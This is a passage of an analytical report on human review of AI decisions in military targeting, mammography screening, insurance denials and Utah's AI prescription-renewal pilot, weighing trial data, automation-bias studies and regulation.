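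Officials' accounts of the AI's role seem to conflict. In March, people familiar with the campaign said human analysts had built the faulty target list over many years, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Reviewers would have checked the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but their outdated information would have given them little reason to doubt it. In September, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, describes this over-reliance as some Central Command staff expecting Maven to flag old or inconsistent data.

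Both accounts could be true. Staff could have checked less carefully because they trusted Maven, even if it did not invent or misread anything. This would be an error of omission, in which staff assume nothing is wrong because the software raised no warning.

According to the same summary, Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If so, some officers were relying on a check that did not exist. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

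On this evidence, the error began in the data, and the commanders who bypassed the alerts then removed a chance to correct it. They reportedly did so because of the pace, which was partly a choice. Forty-two analysts working 12-hour shifts could give each of 1,000 targets an hour of careful review in two days. US doctrine includes an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Shanahan, who first led the Pentagon project that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

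### What the military could measure

One measure of safety is the misidentification rate, the share of strikes that hit something other than what the attackers believed was there. Faster targeting can lower this rate and still increase the number of mistakes. Suppose software halves the rate from 2% to 1% and lets a force strike 5,000 targets instead of 1,000. The number of wrongly struck sites rises from 20 to 50. A limit would therefore have to cover total harm as well as harm per strike.

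Most published figures come from testing people and software separately. Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The data include no result for analysts using Maven. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one US targeting officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it. This reduced the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds, but nobody has published how the error rate changed.

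The US Air Force came closer to a joint test in 2025 with a series of experiments called DASH, in which crews worked on simulated air-battle problems with and without AI. After the third experiment, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's plans were sound, compared with 48% of those made by people alone, who took about 19 minutes. These figures measure the quality of the proposed plans. To show what human reviewers add, the Air Force would also have to report how often crews spotted and rejected the unsound 3%.

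An exercise could test for the failure at Minab by including sites that have changed use, such as a barracks that is now a clinic, in its target list. Reviewers would work through the list at 30 targets an hour and then at 80, and examiners would count the civilian sites that were still on the list after each round. Commanders should take part too, because at Minab the alerts reportedly worked but senior officers overrode them.

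Test results for targeting software may not last, because an enemy responds to whatever the software has learnt to recognise. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. An enemy can also use decoys, or move troops into buildings that look civilian. Medical AI is less exposed to this problem because, although it has to deal with new patients, they do not usually try to deceive it.

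Counting the harm afterwards is difficult too. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Part of the gap came from how the military investigated. If the military assumes that the dead were combatants unless proven otherwise, a poor investigation will miss civilian deaths and make the strikes look safer than they were.

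Secrecy makes such a record hard to challenge. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) reports that the Pentagon had not ordered the third and most thorough stage of its usual damage assessment for Minab by early July. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that could have helped officers who were still planning strikes. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the usual assessment. In October, top officials reportedly intended to withhold the investigation's report until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Even Congress would have struggled to enforce a limit on civilian harm with so little information.

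Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Without results from actual operations, a buyer cannot tell whether such features work.

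### Who may decide to kill

Some people would oppose autonomous weapons even if better data showed a low error rate, because they believe a person must weigh a life before ending it and take responsibility for the killing. States negotiating on autonomous weapons have agreed that people must remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", a statement quoted by Bruun and colleagues. The laws of war also impose duties on the attacker's conduct. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who skips that check has breached the duty even if the target turns out to be military.

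I find no way for an error rate to answer that objection, but a nominal approver does not answer it either.

An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has not seriously weighed that person's life. A reviewer who approved the Minab target from outdated records had not properly verified it; Albergotti points out that even an internet search could have revealed the school. Both would satisfy a rule that a person must approve each strike but fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test. Reviewers like these may also be blamed for mistakes that the pace of work left them little time to catch.

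Anyone who believes on moral grounds that a human should make targeting decisions also has reason to want measurements of how people make them. Such measurements can show whether approvers had the time, information and authority to refuse, and how often they recognised a civilian target. Whether a machine should be allowed to take over the decision if it makes fewer mistakes remains a moral and political question, which measurements cannot settle.

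### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and makes decisions by consensus. In 2025 most states in the expert group supported a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law implies a requirement for such control and judgment, while the United States regarded them as useful guidance for obeying the law. Many states also favoured banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest, but they did not agree on which weapons belong in each group.

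UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026. At a week-long conference in Geneva in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on one. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Campaigners also accused the United States of resisting stronger language.

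Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how large that majority can be. A treaty would still bind only the countries that joined it. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so a ban would probably not have applied at Minab, where people had put the school on the target list and approved the strike.

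## Reading medical images

Nobody has published figures on how accurate targeting officers are when they use Maven. In radiology, researchers have measured the accuracy of doctors alone, software alone and the two together. In Sweden, they have also tested a system in which a software score determines how many radiologists look at each breast scan.

### When a pair beats its members

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI. They counted a combination as having "synergy" only if it outperformed whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. To pool results in different units, they used Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average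 scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly harsh, because the better performer in an experiment is partly determined by luck, and a hospital would have to choose between them beforehand.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%, below the AI's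 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many human oversight rules require. Combinations of people and AI did worse when choosing between fixed options, such as diagnoses, than when creating something. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference.

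*AutoAnalysis*, published by the same team in October 2026, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 mostly newer papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone. Results were also better where people and AI handled different parts of a job.

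In both analyses, however, results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one job, including reading scans.

### Wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions from an AI. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

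| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. However, the radiologists did not also read the scans without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of the 12 may simply have been hard. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs. A wrong grade also does not always mean a missed cancer.

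A smaller British study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, filled part of the gap. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the National Health Service's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the tool. In the residual error formula, m rose from 29% to 61%. A hospital that had estimated m from the readers' unaided work would have underestimated the number of AI errors they missed with the tool by more than half.

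Readers also looked slightly less often and for less time at the cancers the tool had missed. False alarms did less harm, as readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the tool had flagged, up from 21% without it. The researchers advise developers to set their tools to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss some false alarms, but warn against adding more marks to the scans. Readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

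Experience may protect doctors better against AI errors in other kinds of scan. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, the AI sometimes marked harmless features of the brain's blood vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called such scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases.

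These findings are compatible with AI helping radiologists overall. In a 2025 study reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate with AI support. An aid that is usually right can raise a doctor's average accuracy and still make the doctor worse at catching the aid's mistakes, which is what a human oversight requirement relies on the doctor to do.

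### Counting the same evidence twice

In the largest of these experiments on radiologists, the AI performed well and the radiologists took its predictions into account, but their average accuracy did not improve. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each X-ray, the researchers chose whether to also show the radiologist the AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Few chest diseases have a definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five specialists as the right answer.

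The AI saw only the X-rays but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. The best possible combination of its estimates with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's lacked. Radiologists' estimates were 4% closer to the specialists' opinion when they had the clinical history, but seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve their estimates on average and made them about 4% slower.

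The radiologists did not ignore the AI, since their estimates moved towards its predictions. They did better when it was confident that a disease was absent but worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(reported odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds of disease before seeing the AI's prediction. "AI evidence" is how many times more likely that prediction is for a patient with the disease than for one without it. Someone who combined the two perfectly would have b = d = 1, and would count only what the AI added to the evidence they already had. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own opinion. Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from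 the same X-ray.

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI then gives a prediction that is three times as likely for patients with the disease as for patients without it. If the prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 50%. If it is based on new evidence, the odds should rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. A radiologist with b = 0.26 who can't tell these situations apart will report about 57% in both, which is too high in the first and too low in the second.

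Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct only one of these mistakes and could make the other worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how the radiologists actually behaved, the best policy would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. Even if a missed diagnosis were very harmful, radiologists would take part in only about half of the decisions on the condition the researchers examined most closely.

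The study tested one academic AI, designed in 2019, and the radiologists had little time to learn how it behaved. Its effect also varied by radiologist, and 48% of them improved on average when they saw its predictions. Training might therefore change the best division of work between radiologists and AI.

### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. This rule is prescriptive because it fixes the number of readers whatever the scan shows. It also takes up a lot of radiologists' time, mostly on scans of women who do not have breast cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI could select which scans needed a second reader.

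In the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), software randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups after a radiographer had taken her scan. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, an AI called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all scans receiving each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The researchers chose this cutoff because 87–90% of the cancers found by screening in earlier sets of scans had scored 10.

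The AI also influenced the reading itself. Radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. They looked at each of these scans without the marks first. The researchers told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone.

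The researchers set two limits on harm in advance. After about 80,000 women had enrolled, they checked that the AI group's detection rate was above 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. This limit was lenient, since the AI group could have passed with 40% fewer cancers found than in the control group. The stricter limit was on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to find them. The new method would fail unless the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 20% in these cancers.

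*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the full screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
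| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that any increase in interval cancers was narrowly within the 20% limit, but it did not prove that AI-supported reading prevents them.

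Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group, counting interval cancers, and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may explain part of the difference. Radiologists would probably have found some of the extra cancers at a later screening, in which case the women gained from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused illness. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, leans towards the view that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

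Measurement determined how much human review each scan received. The average fell from about 2.1 readings per scan to less than 1.2, and the second radiologist spent their time on the tenth of scans where cancer was most likely. Screening services in many Swedish regions have since started to use AI in this way, according to Lund University.

At least one radiologist read every woman's scans in the MASAI trial. No group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much that radiologist contributed. If the AI's scores predicted cancer as well as they had on the earlier scans, a radiologist reading only scans that scored 1 to 9 would find about one cancer in every 1,200, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening. Staying alert would be difficult with so few cancers to find. In another Swedish study, reported by AuntMinnie, AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists.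 A screening programme could run a trial like MASAI to test whether the single reader is still worthwhile, as MASAI did for the second reader.

### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s policy on whether a doctor must check an AI varies by product. The agency may want evidence about the doctor and software together or about the software alone. It exempts some software altogether if a doctor can check its reasoning.

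The usual evidence for software that helps a doctor find disease in an image is a reader study. Several doctors assess the same set of past cases with and without the software, and the developer compares both sets of answers with the known diagnoses. For example, the developer of OsteoDetect, a program that marks wrist fractures on X-rays, had 24 clinicians read 200 cases before the FDA authorised the program in 2018. They detected fractures more accurately with the program than without it. A study like this tests the doctor and the software together, which the EU's AI Act does not expressly require.

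Good results in a reader study may not hold up in ordinary work. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms. Hospitals adopted it widely after US approval, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI to give a screening result without a doctor reading the image. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

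Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and only about four hours of training, so the trial also covered mistakes beginners might make with the camera. Specialists at a separate centre used more detailed images to make the diagnoses against which the software was judged. Among the 819 patients with analysable results, the software identified 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. After a statistical adjustment for how the trial had recruited patients, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients, compared with targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

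This is a fairly pure example of performance-based assessment, because nobody had to show that a doctor would catch the remaining errors. The specialist will discover most false alarms, but the 25 patients whom the software missed had less protection, since their next test might be a year away. With so few diseased patients, the true detection rate could also have been as low as about 82%, below the target.

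In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from the FDA's device rules by excluding it from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition, listed by Covington (2026), is that the software is meant to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A program that reads mammograms therefore cannot qualify, but one that suggests a drug based on a patient's records might.

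This condition concerns what the developer intends and what the doctor can see, but it does not require anyone to measure whether doctors review the reasoning or catch bad advice. Research supports it only moderately, because explanations made no reliable difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis but were associated with better results in the second.

The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with the current *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The new guidance is more permissive in one respect, because the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against otherwise exempt software merely for offering a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But the National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional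 can really review its advice. That takes some account of automation bias, since a doctor in a hurry is less likely to check, but the FDA still judges the conditions for review rather than its results.

### When the conditions change

A good result in one hospital may not hold in another. In MASAI, 16 radiologists at a single site did all the reading, all the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, and the researchers did not record the women's ethnicity. The comparison with two readers is also less relevant in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

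Evidence from other places is encouraging but weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without it. But the radiologists chose when to use the tool, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

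The software changes too. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara from 2021, and the results on interval cancers appeared in 2026, so a hospital that buys the product now may get a version the trial did not test. The FDA can approve in advance a plan in which the developer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. The developer then doesn't have to submit a new application for each update, but the tests in the plan may cover only the software. The British eye-tracking study shows that a hospital would also need to know how its radiologists respond to the errors the updated software still makes.

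Even an unchanged program can become less accurate when the patients or equipment change. Pesapane warns that this may happen without any visible malfunction. In a system like MASAI's, if a new X-ray machine lowered the risk scores, fewer scans would get a second reader. A hospital could watch for this by tracking the share of scans with each score, which takes days rather than the years it takes for interval cancers to appear. Pesapane also advises radiologists to form an opinion before looking at the AI's output and to note each disagreement with it, so that a department gradually learns where the tool fails.

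Doctors may lose skills that they no longer practise. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

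The study covered 1,443 patients and did not assign them at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. Either way, a hospital that expects doctors to catch an AI's mistakes, or to take over when it breaks down, cannot assume they still perform as well as they did before using it.

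MASAI's method raises a related problem for training. It reserves single reading for radiologists with some experience but cuts the number of readings by almost half, so new radiologists have fewer scans to learn from. Screening programmes could make up some of the loss with archived scans with known outcomes. Experienced radiologists could also read these scans without AI every few months to check whether their skills are fading.

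## Insurance denials and prescription renewals

In breast screening, a later diagnosis shows whether the radiologist was right. But when an insurer refuses to pay for a scan, or a clinic renews someone's blood pressure tablets, usually nobody checks afterwards whether the decision was correct. Two US states have regulated AI in routine decisions like these very differently. California requires a clinician to make every decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Utah is testing an AI that renews prescriptions. Under the plan, doctors first check every renewal before it is issued, then every renewal after it is issued, and finally only a sample.

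### What California's reviewer must do

Health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary and refuse to pay if they think it is not. Insurers in California denied about a quarter of all claims in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), though not always on medical grounds.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) explains that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may decide that care is unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

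California already relied on licensed, competent clinicians to approve or deny coverage requests, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The new law spelled out what those clinicians must consider and added rules for the software. For example, the software may not rely only on data about groups of patients, and insurers must let regulators inspect it.

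The law requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically, to make them as accurate and reliable as possible. This is the closest the law comes to measuring results, but it doesn't define accuracy, set a maximum rate of wrongful denials, or require anyone to measure how many bad recommendations the clinicians accept.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed comparable laws in 2025. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent judgement. Maryland requires insurers to review their tools at least quarterly, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate either.

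### Cigna and UnitedHealth

*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with* (2024), from the California Medical Association, which sponsored SB 1120, cites news reports about insurers' algorithms. The best known is ProPublica's March 2023 investigation of the insurer Cigna. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company considered acceptable for it. It passed mismatches to a company doctor, who could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

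Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. However, a patient may still have to pay the bill if the claim is denied.

A doctor signed all of these denials, so a rule that only required a doctor's decision would not have prevented them. SB 1120 is stricter because it requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. A regulator who found review times that short in an insurer's records would have good evidence of a violation. An average of two minutes would be much harder to judge, and the law sets no minimum review time.

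ProPublica's figures show that the doctors did not review the claims, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. If Cigna's list was medically sound, most of the denials may have been justified.

The case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off payment too early. The news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, frequent agreement between staff and the software would show only that staff were meeting their target. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide for planning care and that physicians made the coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

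The families also alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90%, because about nine in ten appeals against the denials succeeded. But they said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, which would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals out of 100,000 denials. Nobody can calculate the true error rate from appeals alone, because any share of the other 99,800 denials could have been wrong. The 90% figure is probably too high, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

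In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the families argue that the company had violated the terms of its own plan documents, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March, a federal judge in California allowed a narrower version of a patients' lawsuit against Cigna to continue. Neither ruling decided whether the denials were medically justified. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on who made the decisions, so even a victory for the families might not establish how often the software was wrong.

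### Utah's staged test

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive regulations for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, and the state announced the project in January 2026. The agreement lets the AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new drug or change a dose (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026).

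The list contains about 190 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. It excludes controlled substances and injections. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the case looks complicated, the AI passes the patient to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

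In October 2026 Utah approved three more health projects, including one by Nolla Health in which an AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the project's stages, which resemble Doctronic's but have explicit pass marks.

| | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
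| Stage 1 | First 250 patients: a doctor checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it | First 100 patients: two doctors independently approve each prescription |
| Stage 2 | Next 1,000 patients: a doctor checks every decision afterwards | Up to 500 patients: a doctor checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Stage 3 | Doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors check 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
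| Pass mark for moving on | None stated | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written state approval |

Doctronic's agreement requires the company to track certain figures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required levels for them. The company sends the state a monthly report with the numbers of accepted and refused requests, the rates of agreement, complaints, a random sample of cases and any harm it learns of. The state can end the project at any time.

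In the agreement, the state promises not to discipline doctors employed by Doctronic for relying on the AI when they appear as the prescriber on a renewal but have no contact with the patient. A doctor's name on the prescription therefore doesn't show that a doctor considered it.

### What the agreement figures mean

Before the trial produced results, the state cited company data showing that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The figure appears to come from a study by Doctronic's own staff, summarised in the agreement, in which the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations, but its diagnoses matched in only 81%. The study did not test renewals, in which the usual danger is that something has changed since a doctor last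 saw the patient.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports more relevant figures from the first five months of the trial. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who thought this was overcautious in 31% of them.

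For every 1,000 requests, these rates imply 720 recommended renewals, of which the first doctor would question about 65. About 22 would satisfy neither doctor. In the third stage, most of those 22 would reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. The AI would also send about 87 patients to a doctor unnecessarily, which wastes their time but is a much safer mistake.

The 97% figure favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. If a second doctor had also reviewed the approved cases and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have endorsed only about 83% of the AI's recommendations. The choice of measure can determine whether a system passes, since Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% requirement on the first doctor's reviews alone but meet it with the 97% figure.

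In its presentation *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told its medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is reasonable, since doctors differ over borderline cases. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't ask the right question, the doctor and the AI would probably both approve the renewal, and the case would count as a success.

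The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but may not show recent blood tests, a new diagnosis, a pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office accepts that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. But it recommends only that the company encourage patients to share their health records or have a free video appointment, because a strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor.

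The office argues partly that the approved list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included certain blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and the same memorandum proposes that patients on those blood thinners have current laboratory results on file and that patients on chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office makes a stronger argument when it points out that ordinary renewals are often careless too, with a covering doctor approving a queue of requests after little individual review. Neither Utah nor Doctronic has published an error rate for ordinary renewals, so there is no baseline.

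The early stages include too few patients to rule out rare serious harm. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a serious injury would show only that the rate is below about 1.2%. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of treating the first 250 without such an injury, and a 29% chance of treating all 1,250 patients in the first two stages without one.

### The doctors' objections

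Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the project immediately. They had learnt of the agreement only after the service started. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, because patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, gave the example of a patient on blood thinners who develops a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association has raised similar concerns, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension.

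Utah refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the project was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. Utah thus relied on the same safeguard as California for the first stage, before publishing any evidence about how well the reviewers caught mistakes.

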